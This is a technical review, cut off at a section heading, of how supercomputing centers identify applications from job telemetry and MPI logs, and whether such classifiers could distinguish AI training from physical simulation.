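# Identifying applications from job telemetry at supercomputing centers, and whether it can tell AI training from simulation

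## What a supercomputing center records about a job, and how a classifier is scored

A supercomputer consists of many computers, called nodes, connected by a fast network. Universities, weather services and national laboratories run these machines for hundreds of researchers at a time. To run a program, a researcher submits a short script that specifies the program, the number of nodes and the number of hours. This request is called a job. Software called the scheduler queues jobs and starts each one when enough nodes are free. While a job runs, the center measures its processor use, memory, network traffic, file access and power. These measurements are called job telemetry. Application fingerprinting means using them to infer which program, or which kind of program, a job runs.

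Supercomputing centers began fingerprinting jobs, or identifying applications from their telemetry, to help manage their machines. In *Taxonomist*, a study from Boston University and Sandia National Laboratories, Ates, Tuncer and colleagues (2018) wanted to detect cryptocurrency miners and password crackers, help schedulers separate programs that use the network heavily, and inform the purchase of the next machine by showing what the current one runs. The same machines now run both physical simulations and AI training, so the records that centers already keep might also show how much of a supercomputer is used for training.

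### One job, layer by layer

A chemist might submit a job to Perlmutter, the supercomputer at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in Berkeley. Perlmutter has 1,792 nodes with four NVIDIA A100 GPUs each. A GPU, originally a graphics chip, performs thousands of arithmetic operations at once, which suits both simulation and AI.

The scheduler, a program called Slurm, makes the first record of a job. *A Practical Two-Stage Framework for GPU Resource and Power Prediction* (Oztop, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) lists the record's main fields: the user, a job name chosen by the user, the account to charge, the user's scientific field, the nodes, GPUs and memory requested, and a time limit. Slurm also keeps the start time, the end time and the list of nodes. Some of these fields give a decent hint about the application, since an account in climate science probably runs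 climate codes. But the hint is about the person, and a climate scientist can train a neural network on the same account.

Once the job starts, the Lightweight Distributed Metric Service (LDMS) samples every node. *Large-scale Persistent Numerical Data Source Monitoring System Experiences* (Brandt, Gentile and colleagues, 2016) describes its use on Blue Waters, a 27,648-node machine in Illinois. A small program on each node reads the counters that the operating system and network card maintain. A few service nodes fetch the readings directly from the compute nodes' memory, which takes no processor time from the job, and send them to storage. The team tested for slowdown and found none that was statistically significant. At first the nodes took samples at different times, so their readings couldn't be compared, and the team had to synchronize sampling across the whole machine to within about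 four milliseconds.

Each LDMS sample on Perlmutter records the node and time but not the job number. Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, therefore matched each sample to the job Slurm had placed on that node at that time. The match is unambiguous when one job has the node to itself, but when several jobs share a node, their traces are mixed together.

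NVIDIA supplies two interfaces for monitoring its GPUs. The simpler one, NVML, reports power, temperature, memory in use and a percentage called "utilization". Many readers misunderstand this percentage, which NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* documentation defines as the share of the last sample period in which at least one kernel, a piece of GPU code, was running. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) points out that a job can show 100% utilization while keeping only one of an A100's 108 multiprocessors busy. The other interface, DCGM, has finer counters for the share of multiprocessors at work, the activity of the 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic circuits and of the tensor cores (circuits for multiplying matrices), memory traffic, and traffic between GPUs. On Perlmutter, LDMS collects the DCGM counters every 10 seconds, and users cannot change that rate.

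Other tools record the program rather than the hardware. XALT, from the Texas Advanced Computing Center, hooks into the linker, the tool that assembles a program from its parts. It also makes Linux run a few lines of XALT's code before and after each program. XALT stores the program's path, its run time and the libraries it loaded. Recording a run takes less than a hundredth of a second. XALT misses programs that have all their libraries built into a single file, unless the user built them with XALT's version of the linker.

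Most large simulations exchange data through the Message Passing Interface (MPI), and a tool called Integrated Performance Monitoring (IPM) can log each MPI call. Ates and colleagues note that someone has to link IPM into the program and that it can slow the program by up to 5%. File-access logs record what a job reads and writes, and many centers collect them with a tool called Darshan.

Power readings come from the GPU's sensor, the node or the building's meters. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, warn against treating power as a measure of work done. In one job, an L40S GPU drew around 110 watts while the program was loaded but doing almost nothing, compared with 35 watts when no program was loaded. Nearly all of these records come from software that the operator controls and could alter.

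Sampling rates vary by a factor of 600 across published deployments. The last row below comes from *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026), which used an extension of NVML with finer counters.

| System | What the team sampled | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton research cluster, 319 GPUs | DCGM counters | 100 milliseconds | Sheinberg and colleagues |
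| Volta (Sandia), 52 nodes | 721 metrics per node, through LDMS | 1 second | Ates and colleagues |
| Academic AI cluster, 756 GPUs | NVML, DCGM and operating-system counters | 1 second | Lei and colleagues |
| Perlmutter, 1,792 GPU nodes | DCGM counters, through LDMS | 10 seconds | Cankur and colleagues |
| Blue Waters, 27,648 nodes | Node and network counters, through LDMS | 1 minute | Brandt and colleagues |
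| Production monitoring over four weeks | NVML counters | 1 minute | Wassermann and colleagues |

DCGM can sample at most once every tenth of a second. Large machines sample less often, partly to save storage. The Princeton data came to about 1.5 gigabytes per node per day, and at that rate Perlmutter's GPU nodes would produce about 2.7 terabytes a day.

### Why the program's name does not settle the matter

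A center can often look up which program a user started instead of inferring it from measurements. Oztop and colleagues identified 32,322 runs of VASP, a materials-science code, by the name of the executable file. Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues (2025), in *SIREN*, collected records from twelve volunteers on LUMI, a European supercomputer, and identified all but one of the programs in the volunteers' own directories from file names and paths alone.

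Volunteers have nothing to hide, however, and users choose their own file names. Researchers compile their own programs, and compilers name their output a.out by default, so two files with that name may have nothing in common. Script names like submit128.sh don't identify the program either. A checksum of the file doesn't help much, because recompiling a program changes the checksum completely. One LUMI volunteer ran the climate model ICON from 175 different executable files. Jakobsche and colleagues instead used fuzzy hashes, which change only a little when the file changes a little, and found that their one nameless program was also ICON. This method works when a related program is already in the collection.

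Python jobs are harder to identify, and most AI training runs under Python. The record shows the name of the Python interpreter whether the script trains a language model or averages a column of figures. XALT and SIREN also list the packages that the script imports. A neural-network package in the list is evidence of training, but people also use those packages to run finished models or to put a small network inside a simulation. SIREN records nothing inside containers, the sealed software bundles in which AI developers commonly ship their code.

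Telemetry could help identify applications because it records how a job uses the hardware, which doesn't depend on the name the user chose. A program that multiplies matrices for a week will load the same circuits whatever its file is called.

### A training step and a simulation time step

An AI model is a long list of numbers, its weights, and training adjusts them in a loop. Each turn of the loop starts with a batch of examples, such as passages of text. In the forward pass the program runs the batch through the model and computes the loss, one number that measures how wrong the predictions were. In the backward pass it works back through the same calculations to find the gradient: for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Then it updates the weights. In the simplest version,

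new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

and the next batch follows. With many GPUs, each commonly holds a copy of the model and handles its own share of the batch. The GPUs must then average their gradients before the update, through an operation called an all-reduce, or the copies would drift apart. Every so often the program saves a checkpoint, a copy of its state from which it can restart.

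A simulation also runs in a loop, but each turn moves a physical system forward in time. Take heat spreading through a metal plate. The program divides the plate into square cells and stores a temperature for each. One time step computes

new temperature = old + k × (left + right + above + below − 4 × old)

for every cell, where k depends on the metal, the cell size and the length of the step. On many nodes, each process owns a patch of the plate and needs the temperatures just across its borders, so neighboring processes swap their edges before every step. This is the halo exchange.

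Telemetry might show several differences between training and simulation. Most of the arithmetic in training is multiplication of large matrices, usually done on tensor cores at 16-bit or lower precision, while many simulations need 64-bit numbers. The all-reduce in training involves every GPU and moves more data as the number of weights grows, whereas the halo exchange in a simulation only connects neighbors.

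Each of these tendencies has exceptions. VASP repeats a cycle of matrix algebra and Fourier transforms until the answer stops changing, instead of working on a plate divided into patches. The DCGM tensor counter registers activity on any tensor circuit. On an A100, those circuits can also do 64-bit arithmetic, so a simulation heavy in matrix algebra can raise the count. Simulations also use all-reduces, for small tasks such as adding up the total energy. Rhythm alone does not distinguish training from simulation, because both run in loops. Sheinberg and colleagues found highly periodic communication in the multi-GPU jobs they examined, on a cluster where chemistry and chemical engineering departments had reserved about 61% of the GPU time.

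Sampling also loses detail. Perlmutter's readings are ten seconds apart, so if a training step takes half a second, twenty steps pass between readings. The readings can then show the general mix of activity, but not the order of forward pass, backward pass and update.

### From telemetry to a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each job to a class. Its builders need past jobs whose classes, called labels, they already know. Ates and colleagues had good labels because they ran the programs themselves. Lei and colleagues sorted jobs into training, batch inference and serving by keywords in the job records, and say these labels are only suitable for coarse grouping. When labels come from keywords, a classifier's score measures its agreement with those labels, even when the labels are wrong.

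The next step is to summarize the whole recording as a fixed set of numbers, called features. Ates and colleagues cut 40 seconds from each end of a run to exclude start-up and shutdown, then reduced each metric to eleven statistics, such as the mean, maximum and 95th percentile. With 721 metrics, this gives up to 7,931 numbers per node. Runs of different lengths can then be compared, but the order of events within each run is lost.

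A learning algorithm then searches for rules that link features to labels. A common choice is a random forest, which builds many decision trees on different parts of the data. Each tree classifies a job through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether mean memory traffic is above a certain value, and the forest picks the label that most trees predict. The builders test the classifier on jobs they kept out of training.

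### Scores

In an invented example, a center runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are AI training and the rest are simulation, and a detector flags the jobs it classifies as training.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Simulation | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the detector finds, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless jobs that it flags, 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 90 of 288, or about 31%. The F-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.46. Accuracy is the share of all jobs that the detector classifies correctly, 97.9% in this case, but a detector that never flagged anything would reach 99%.

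The culprit is the base rate, the share of all jobs that truly belong to the class, here 1%. Write r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and b for the base rate:

precision = r × b ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

If half of the jobs are AI training, the same detector's precision rises to about 98% and its F-score to 0.94. Testing on equal numbers of each class therefore gives a far better F-score than the detector would get at a center where training is rare. For classifiers with more than two classes, Ates and colleagues average precision and recall over all classes before they compute the F-score. Such an average can stay high even when the classifier does badly on one class.

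### Three different questions

In most published work, the classifier identifies which known program a job runs. This is called closed-set classification. Every job in the test runs one of the programs in the training data, so the classifier only has to pick the nearest match. If a job runs a program that isn't in the training data, the classifier will still label it as one that is.

Supercomputing centers constantly run new programs, so a classifier needs to recognize when a job's program is unknown. An open-set test checks this by including jobs that belong to no class from training. Ates and colleagues label a job "unknown" when the share of trees in the forest that agree on an answer falls below a threshold. If the threshold is too high, familiar programs with unfamiliar inputs are also labeled unknown, and if it is too low, a new program is labeled as whichever known program it most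 resembles.

Success at the other two tasks does not show that a classifier can tell AI training from simulation. Each of these classes includes many programs, some not yet written. Labeling a program "unknown" does not answer the question, since an unknown program may be either. A classifier can also score perfectly by recognizing individual programs and memorizing each one's class, without having learned anything about training in general.

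The remedy is a held-out test, which keeps an input, a program or a machine out of training entirely. The choice of what to hold out determines what the test measures. If the researchers split their runs at random, a test job may be a near copy of a training job, with the same program and input. Holding out an input shows whether the classifier can handle a known program with a new problem. To test whether it can tell AI training from simulation, the researchers have to hold out whole programs of both kinds, training the classifier on some simulation codes and AI models and testing it on others. They would also need to hold out a machine if the detector is meant to work at more than one center. Some features may not even be available on the new machine, because some chips lack some of the counters, as Lei and colleagues found across their six types of GPU.

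## Message traffic at Berkeley Lab: halo exchange in simulation, all-reduce in AI training

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which runs NERSC, made some of the early attempts to identify supercomputer programs from their behavior. They mainly used the messages that a job's processes send each other. These messages might also help distinguish AI training from simulation, because the gradient all-reduce used in training is a different operation from the halo exchange used in simulation. But the two Berkeley studies with the fullest published results tested only scientific codes and benchmarks, so the comparison with training has to be based on calculation.

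### The message log

Sean Peisert, a computer-security researcher at the laboratory, asked in *Fingerprinting Communication and Computation on HPC Machines* (2010) whether a job resembles the user's earlier jobs, the work the user proposed when applying for computing time, or something the machine should not run at all. Security teams usually watch network packets, but doing that in real time would slow a supercomputer down, and its users object to any loss of speed. Peisert instead used the MPI logs that NERSC was already collecting with IPM to study performance.

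IPM can log at five levels of detail. The most detailed level records every call in order, with the processors synchronized as closely as possible, and the least detailed gives only job-wide totals for each kind of call. More detailed logging takes more time. Peisert chose the second-least detailed level, which combines identical calls but keeps the sender and receiver. Whalen, Peisert and Bishop (2012), in *Multiclass Classification of Distributed Memory Parallel Computations*, print a typical entry: a send of 599,136 bytes to process 1, made 26 times. The entry doesn't show when those sends happened. If a program has two phases with different traffic, both are counted in the same totals, and Peisert suspected that the busier phase could hide the quieter one.

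Peisert considered the slowdown from the existing logs negligible, but the Taxonomist team put it at up to 5%. The more serious limitation is that a job produces no log if its owner leaves IPM out of the program.

### Peisert's twenty runs

Peisert had twenty runs of nine programs, among them Cactus (general relativity), fvCAM (the atmosphere), GTC (fusion plasmas) and PARATEC (materials). He trained his classifiers on ten runs, nine of which used 64 processors, and tested them on the other ten, which all used 256. Recognizing a program at four times the scale is a harder and more useful test than a random split.

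His first attempt gave the classifier one row of data per processor. Each row held the processor's number, its ratio of one-to-one messages to collective calls (calls that involve many processes at once), the share of other processors it wrote to, and three similar quantities. He tried four learning methods, including nearest neighbor, which gives each test row the label of the most similar training row. All four scored zero on Cactus, and nearest neighbor misclassified Cactus, PARATEC and two other programs as MHD2D, a plasma code.

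Peisert's explanation is that processor 0 often coordinates the others and behaves differently, while the rest behave much alike, so including a row for every processor adds mostly repetition and obscures the useful information. Another possible cause is that MHD2D was the only program with 256-processor runs in the training data, and the processor's number was one of the features. For example, the only training rows with processor numbers near 200 came from MHD2D, so the classifier may have been matching the size of the run.

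The second attempt used one row per run, with twelve features describing processor 0, processor 1 and the averages over all processors. Most of the features were ratios or percentages, which depend less on the size of the run. This time, nearest neighbor and one version of naive Bayes, a method that treats each feature as separate evidence, each got eight of nine runs right. Peisert counted a match between two differently configured runs of the same program as correct.

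The "eight of nine" score excludes Hypre, a solver for large systems of equations, because Peisert had no Hypre run to train on. His results table contradicts his text by listing Hypre as correct under two of the methods. Three of the nine runs were of GTC, so the score covers only seven programs, and one more mistake would have lowered it by eleven percentage points. Peisert called the work preliminary and wrote that validating it would take tens or even hundreds of logs.

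He also considered users who might disguise their programs by adding messages to imitate an approved code. Supercomputer programs depend on efficient communication, so he expected the extra messages to slow the program down, perhaps substantially, but he did not test this.

### Twenty-nine programs, one call at a time

Whalen and colleagues had far more data, with 1,681 logs from 29 programs, some of which ran on thousands of processes. They logged the simpler programs themselves and got the rest from specialists willing to log their own work. Their long-term aim was to flag jobs whose traffic didn't fit any authorized program, but their reported scores come from a closed-set test, in which every log came from one of the 29 programs.

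They turned each log entry into a row of numbers: the kind of call, the bytes sent, the process numbers and the number of repeats. The logs came to hundreds of gigabytes, too much for their software, so they kept 5% of the data and resampled it until every program had the same number of rows. Of the three methods they compared, naive Bayes reached an average F-score of 80.7%, an extension that lets each feature also depend on one other feature reached 88.1%, and a random forest reached 88.3%. The improvement over naive Bayes makes sense because features in these logs are correlated. In Cactus, for example, the messages that repeat most often are also very small.

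These scores are for single calls, not whole jobs. Whalen and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the rows into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. They describe no step that keeps all rows from one run in the same part. Calls from a single run could therefore appear in both training and testing, as could duplicate rows created by the resampling. A process number can also identify the program. For example, a call from process 10,000 could only come from TGYRO, a fusion code, because no other program in the collection ran on that many processes.

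So the 88% figure is weak evidence of how well the method would identify a run that was not in its training data. Accuracy might be lower without these near copies to train on, or higher because a job contains many calls and a vote among them could correct individual errors.

PARATEC was the hardest program to identify, with a recall of 63.1%. In about 11% of the misclassifications of PARATEC, the classifier labeled it as VASP, another materials code, and in another 11% as one of two programs that do similar linear algebra. Whalen and colleagues found that most errors were between programs that share a library or belong to the same "dwarf", a class of programs with a common pattern of computation and communication, such as structured grids, spectral methods or dense linear algebra. They expected that a classifier would score substantially higher if it identified the dwarf instead of the program,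 but they did not test this.

Even a perfect dwarf classifier might not pick out AI training, because AI training fits best under the dense linear algebra dwarf. Five of the 29 programs also belong to that dwarf, including codes from astrophysics and atomic physics.

In later workshop slides, Peisert (2016) reported 95–99% accuracy on the same 1,681 logs with a hybrid of machine learning and graph matching. Graph matching treats processes as points and messages as lines between them, and looks for similar structures in two jobs. The earlier 88% was an F-score, which is a different measure from accuracy, so the two results are not directly comparable.

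In a 2013 workshop paper, *Identifying HPC Codes via Performance Logs and Machine Learning*, Orianna DeMasi, Taghrid Samak and David Bailey identified applications from the system-utilization data that IPM collects, according to Ates and colleagues. Berkeley Lab describes the project behind the paper in *A Mathematical and Data-Driven Approach to Intrusion Detection for High-Performance Computing*. The project adapted a technique called a rule ensemble, which produces a ranked list of rules instead of a large model that is hard to interpret (DeMasi, Meza and Bailey, 2011, *Dimension Reduction Using Rule Ensemble Machine Learning Methods*). The top rule would help show whether a classifier had found something that many AI training jobs share, such as the size of their all-reduces, or had only recognized one program by a message length peculiar to it.

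### How a halo exchange fills the matrix

A communication matrix shows how many bytes each process sends to each other process, with a row for each sender and a column for each receiver. Whalen and colleagues show such matrices for several codes. In the matrix for fvCAM, the traffic lies close to the diagonal because each process mostly sends data to processes with nearby numbers.

The reason is the way grid simulations divide their work. Suppose 64 processes share a cube of air, arranged four by four by four. The program numbers them along the first direction, then the second, then the third. An interior process has six neighbors, whose numbers differ from its own by 1, 4 or 16. Before each time step, it does the following:

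1. It copies the outermost layer of cells on each of its six faces.
2. It sends each layer to the neighbor across that face.
3. It receives six layers in return and stores them around its own block.
4. It computes the new value of every cell in the block.

In the matrix, these messages form thin lines parallel to the diagonal, at distances of 1, 4 and 16. Only 288 (about 7%) of the 4,032 cells that pair two different processes contain anything.

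The amount of data depends on the surface of the block, not its volume. A cube with s cells along each edge, at 8 bytes per value, sends

halo bytes per variable = 6 × s² × 8

A block with 512 cells along each edge sends about 12.6 megabytes per step for one variable, or 1.2% of the roughly 1.07 gigabytes it holds for that variable. Real codes send more if they track several variables, such as pressure and wind, or if their equations need values from more than one cell beyond the border.

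Spreading the same simulation over eight times as many processes halves each edge of the block of cells that a process handles. Each process then has an eighth as many cells but sends a quarter as much data.

### How GPUs average a gradient

When every GPU holds a complete copy of the model, the GPUs often average their gradients with a ring all-reduce, in which each GPU sends data only to the next one in a circle.

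With four GPUs, each splits its gradient into four chunks. In the first round, GPU 1 sends its first chunk to GPU 2, GPU 2 sends its second chunk to GPU 3, and so on around the circle. Each receiver adds the incoming chunk to its own corresponding chunk and passes on the sum in the next round. After three rounds, each GPU holds one chunk that contains the sum from all four. In three more rounds, the GPUs pass the finished chunks around until each GPU has all of them.

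Each GPU has then sent six chunks, each a quarter of the gradient. For N GPUs and a gradient of D bytes, the amount is

bytes sent per GPU = 2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × D

A model with 7 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each, has a gradient of 14 gigabytes. Each GPU sends about 27.6 gigabytes per training step when there are 64 GPUs and about 28 gigabytes when there are 1,024, so adding GPUs barely changes the amount each one sends.

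That is about 2,200 times the 12.6 megabytes of the halo exchange, but both figures are per step, and steps differ in duration. Suppose the simulation exchanges ten variables and completes twenty steps a second, while a training step takes ten seconds. The simulation then sends about 2.5 gigabytes a second per process and the training job about 2.8 per GPU, so a network counter would show nearly the same rate for both.

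The matrix does not cleanly separate AI training from simulation either. In a ring all-reduce, GPU 1 writes to GPU 2 and GPU 2 writes to GPU 3, so the physical traffic forms a line next to the diagonal. A simulation that cuts its domain into consecutive slices produces a similar line on each side of the diagonal.

An MPI log would not show the ring, because the program makes one all-reduce call and leaves the individual messages to the library. The log would record the call's name and size but no receiver, and a single call may carry only part of the gradient. PyTorch, a widely used training library, groups gradients into buckets of about 25 megabytes by default, so that it can start sending some while still computing others. The 14-gigabyte gradient would then appear as roughly 560 medium-sized all-reduces.

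### Simulations with global traffic, and training without it

All-reduces in simulations often come from the conjugate gradient method, which solves large systems of equations by repeatedly improving a guess. Berkeley Lab's *Characterization of DOE Mini-apps* includes one example, Nekbone, which represents the main computation of the fluid-dynamics code Nek5000. The textbook method needs two sums over the whole grid in each iteration. Every process adds up its own part, and an all-reduce combines the parts. A long simulation may make millions of these calls, but each carries only a single number, usually 8 bytes. A classifier would confuse such a solver with training if it counted all-reduces instead of measuring their size.

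Simulations that use Fourier transforms are harder to distinguish from training by message volume. The transforms split a field, such as the velocity of a fluid, into waves of different lengths, and need complete lines of the grid in every direction. If each process holds a slice of the grid, it has complete lines in two directions but only fragments in the third. To assemble complete lines in the third, each process has to send a piece of its slice to every other process. This all-to-all exchange fills the entire matrix. With 64 processes and the same number of cells as before, each process sends about 1.06 gigabytes per variable, 84 times as much as in the halo exchange.

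Plane-wave chemistry codes such as PARATEC and VASP combine Fourier transforms with dense matrix algebra. They describe electrons as sums of waves and repeatedly calculate how much the electron states overlap. For 10,000 states, the table of overlaps has 100 million entries, or 1.6 gigabytes at 16 bytes each. If every process keeps a full copy and contributes part of each entry, the program needs an all-reduce over all 1.6 gigabytes. The gradient of a language model with 800 million parameters is the same size at 2 bytes per parameter. These codes are probably the hardest case for a rule that identifies AI training by its large all-reduces, and materials codes are among the most common programs at many centers.

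Training has its own exceptions, especially when the model is too large for one GPU:

- In pipeline parallelism, each group of GPUs holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the group with the next layers. These are one-to-one messages between neighbors, much like a halo exchange between slices.
- A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each piece of text to only a few of them. When the experts sit on different GPUs, the pieces travel in an all-to-all exchange, as in a Fourier transform.
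- In sharded training, each GPU stores only part of the weights and gradients. The program gathers weights when it needs them and leaves each part of the summed gradient on a single GPU, so it may never call an all-reduce on the full gradient.

Other training jobs communicate rarely or not at all. A model trained on one GPU needs no averaging, and the formula gives zero when N is 1. In larger jobs, each copy of the model can train alone for hundreds of steps before averaging. If the 7-billion-parameter job averaged every 500 steps, its traffic would fall to about 55 megabytes per step, less than the ten-variable simulation sends.

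The table compares these cases, with 64 processes or GPUs in each.

| Operation | Each process or GPU sends to | Amount sent by each |
|---|---|---|
| Halo exchange, 512³ cells, one variable | up to 6 neighbors | 12.6 MB per time step |
| Sum in a conjugate gradient solver | all, through an all-reduce | a few bytes per sum |
| Rearrangement for a Fourier transform, one variable | all 63 others | 1.06 GB per rearrangement |
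| Gradient all-reduce, 7 billion parameters | the next GPU in the ring | 27.6 GB per training step |
| The same, averaged every 500 steps | the next GPU in the ring | 55 MB per training step, on average |

No single feature separates AI training from simulation, but a combination might. A job that reduces gigabytes at regular intervals, never exchanges halos and makes no 8-byte sums would look much more like ordinary training than like most simulations. Testing this would require logs from many programs of both kinds, with some programs held out entirely. The logs should include plane-wave codes and mixture-of-experts models. Neither Peisert nor Whalen and colleagues had any AI training jobs in their data.

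### What a center can see of the traffic

A center that repeated the Berkeley method today might record almost no communication from AI training jobs. Most training on NVIDIA GPUs communicates through NCCL, NVIDIA's library for collective operations. An all-reduce in NCCL is not an MPI call, so IPM would not record it.

An empty MPI log from a job that keeps the network busy is a hint that the job is AI training, but some GPU simulations, including the GPU version of VASP, can also use NCCL. NCCL can write its own log, although the user normally controls whether it does.

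Network cards count traffic whichever library sends it, and Ates and colleagues included network counters among Taxonomist's features. These counters record the volume entering and leaving a node, but not always where it goes, so a center usually can't rebuild the communication matrix from them. Each reading also combines many steps. On Blue Waters, LDMS read the counters once a minute. At that rate, one reading would cover six of the ten-second training steps above, or 1,200 steps of the simulation, and both jobs would appear as a steady flow.

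Traffic between GPUs in the same node may bypass the network card. On a machine with four GPUs per node, a ring of 64 GPUs crosses from one node to the next only 16 times. Each GPU still sends 27.6 gigabytes per step, but three of the four in each node send it to another GPU in that node. The network cards therefore carry 27.6 gigabytes per node per step instead of 110. To measure the rest, the center needs DCGM's counters for the links between GPUs.

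*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using the size of gradient traffic differently, by restricting the network to make large-scale training impractical. It describes groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry text into and out of a trained model, but not the gradients that several groups would need to exchange to train together.

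Suppose the outside link carries one gigabit, or 125 megabytes, per second. Even if each group first averages its gradients internally, it must exchange up to 28 gigabytes with the other groups, which takes almost four minutes. That delay would make a job impractically slow if it came after every ten-second step, but would add only about 5% to the running time if the groups averaged every 500 steps. Scher and Thiergart themselves warn that advances in distributed training could let several smaller sites carry out a large run together.

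The limit would slow a simulation far more. A group of 128 of the blocks described above, arranged eight by four by four, has 160 outer faces and must send about 3.4 gigabytes per step for ten variables. Over the same link, each step would take 27 seconds instead of 0.05 seconds. Such a limit could suit a data center that only runs trained AI models, but a supercomputing center could not adopt it and still run large simulations.

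## Taxonomist at Sandia: eleven known programs and everything else

Ates and colleagues designed Taxonomist to use measurements that a center can collect from every job, with or without MPI, so unlike the Berkeley method, it needs no log of a program's messages. LDMS was already sampling their machine, and they report that it uses under 2 megabytes of memory per node and about 0.01% of processor time.

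### The eleven programs

The team worked on Volta, a 52-node Cray supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories. Each node has two 12-core Intel processors and 64 gigabytes of memory. The metrics cover memory, processor time and network traffic, but not GPUs.

Six of the eleven programs come from the NAS Parallel Benchmarks, small programs that NASA wrote to imitate the calculations in fluid dynamics. The other five are proxy applications, cut-down versions of larger scientific codes. Two simulate molecules, two compute on grids, and one, Kripke, simulates particles moving through matter. Ates and colleagues chose the eleven to represent typical supercomputer work, but none of them trains a neural network, so the study provides no direct evidence about AI training.

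Each program ran on four nodes with three different inputs. Four of the programs also ran on 32 nodes with a fourth input. The team used Cray's compilers for all eleven, so its tests don't show whether Taxonomist would still recognize a program built with a different compiler.

### From 721 metrics to a label

Taxonomist processes a job in six steps:

1. After the job ends, Taxonomist takes the 721 metrics that LDMS recorded on each node and cuts 40 seconds from each end.
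2. It drops metrics that never change and converts running totals, such as packets sent so far, into the increase since the last reading.
3. It reduces each remaining metric to eleven statistics, including two measures of shape (how lopsided the readings are and how much they run to extremes).
4. It rescales each statistic to run from 0 to 1 over the range seen in the training runs.
5. Eleven classifiers, one for each program, each give a confidence that the node was running that program.
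6. The node gets the name of the program with the highest confidence, or the label "unknown" if no confidence reaches 0.75.

Taxonomist uses a separate random forest for each of the eleven programs, so all eleven can give low confidence for a job that runs something else. A single forest would have to divide its trees' votes among the eleven names, and one of them could still get a large share. Separate forests also let a center add a program later without retraining every classifier.

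Taxonomist labels each node separately, so a four-node job gets four labels. This lets it recognize a program that runs on a different number of nodes than it did in the training data.

The team tried a range of thresholds in two tests, one with an unfamiliar input and one with an unfamiliar program, and chose 0.75 because it gave the best average F-score. The scores the team reports for those two tests therefore reflect the most favorable threshold.

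### What the scores measure

The table lists the five tests and the results for random forests, the best of the methods that the team tried.

| Test | Training data | Test data | Correct answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 11 programs, all inputs | Other runs of the same programs and inputs | The program's name | F-score 1.000 |
| Input removed | 11 programs, one input missing | Runs with all inputs | The program's name | Successful up to a threshold of 0.9 |
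| Program removed | 10 programs | All 11 programs | "Unknown" for the missing one | Right in most cases |
| Unwanted software | 11 programs | Five miners and a password cracker | "Unknown" | Almost perfect |
| Ordinary jobs | 11 programs | 58,366 jobs by Volta's users | "Unknown" | Almost perfect |

The perfect score comes from the first test, which Ates and colleagues call unrealistic because the training data included every program and every input. Even a single decision tree scored 0.998. A random forest that used only power readings, following an earlier study of power signatures, scored 0.931.

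The next two tests are harder, but not as hard as they sound. When the team removed an input from training, it left the test data unchanged, so about two-thirds of the test runs still used inputs that appeared in training. Likewise, when it removed a program, ten of the eleven programs in the test still appeared in training.

A classifier can therefore get a high F-score in the removed-program test by identifying the other programs correctly, even if it mislabels every run of the removed one. Suppose each of the eleven programs has the same number of runs, and a classifier with no "unknown" label gives every run of the removed program the name of one other program but labels all other runs correctly. Its average recall is 10 ÷ 11, or 0.91. Its average precision is 9.5 ÷ 11, or 0.86, because precision is one half for the program whose name was wrongly applied and zero for the "unknown" class.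 These averages give an F-score of 0.89.

A more informative measure is how often Taxonomist recognized the missing program as new. The conference paper says only that it did so in the majority of cases. *Automating telemetry- and trace-based analytics on large-scale distributed systems* (Ateş, 2020), the doctoral thesis of Taxonomist's lead author, gives a figure of more than 95% of cases. If that figure counts only runs of the missing program, it is a strong result for these eleven programs.

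Taxonomist scored lowest on BT and SP, two NAS benchmarks that solve similar equations in similar ways. When one was missing from training, Taxonomist tended to label it as the other. So whether Taxonomist labels a new program "unknown" depends on how closely that program resembles the known ones, and a center with hundreds of known programs would have many more similar pairs than a test with eleven.

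The team also looked at which metric contributed most to identifying each program. This metric varied by program and could measure memory, processor time or network traffic. Metrics that differ this way can still identify individual programs, but the results don't suggest any feature that simulations share and AI training lacks.

### Miners, a password cracker and 58,366 ordinary jobs

Ates and colleagues then tested Taxonomist on software that supercomputing centers usually forbid. They ran five cryptocurrency miners and a password cracker called John the Ripper, with 194 password formats as the cracker's inputs. A miner repeats a scrambling calculation on successive guesses until a result meets a target. The miners ran in benchmark mode, so they earned no money.

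None of these programs were in Taxonomist's training data, and the team counted the label "unknown" as correct. Random forests labeled almost all of them correctly. In their slides, Ates and colleagues call the result "perfect classification". Ateş's thesis goes further, concluding that miners and password crackers have very distinctive fingerprints compared with scientific applications and that this approach can therefore detect them easily.

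The last test in the table undermines that conclusion. The team gave the same classifiers 58,366 jobs that 28 users had run on Volta between August 2016 and January 2017, and again counted "unknown" as correct. The score was almost perfect, so Taxonomist gave the laboratory's everyday work the same label as the miners.

If Volta's staff had treated "unknown" as an alarm, they would have had more than 300 alarms a day on a machine with 52 nodes. Recall and the false-positive rate would both be close to 1, so precision would about equal the base rate, and a flagged job would be no more likely to be a miner than one picked at random. A program that labeled every job "unknown" would also have scored perfectly on both tests.

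The experiment shows that miners look different from eleven benchmarks, but not that they look different from the other programs people run on Volta, which is what a security team would need to know. A center could reduce the number of unknown jobs by training the classifier on all the programs its users normally run. But new scientific programs would still get the same label as miners, and so would any AI training job that didn't closely resemble a known program.

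### What a trained class would add

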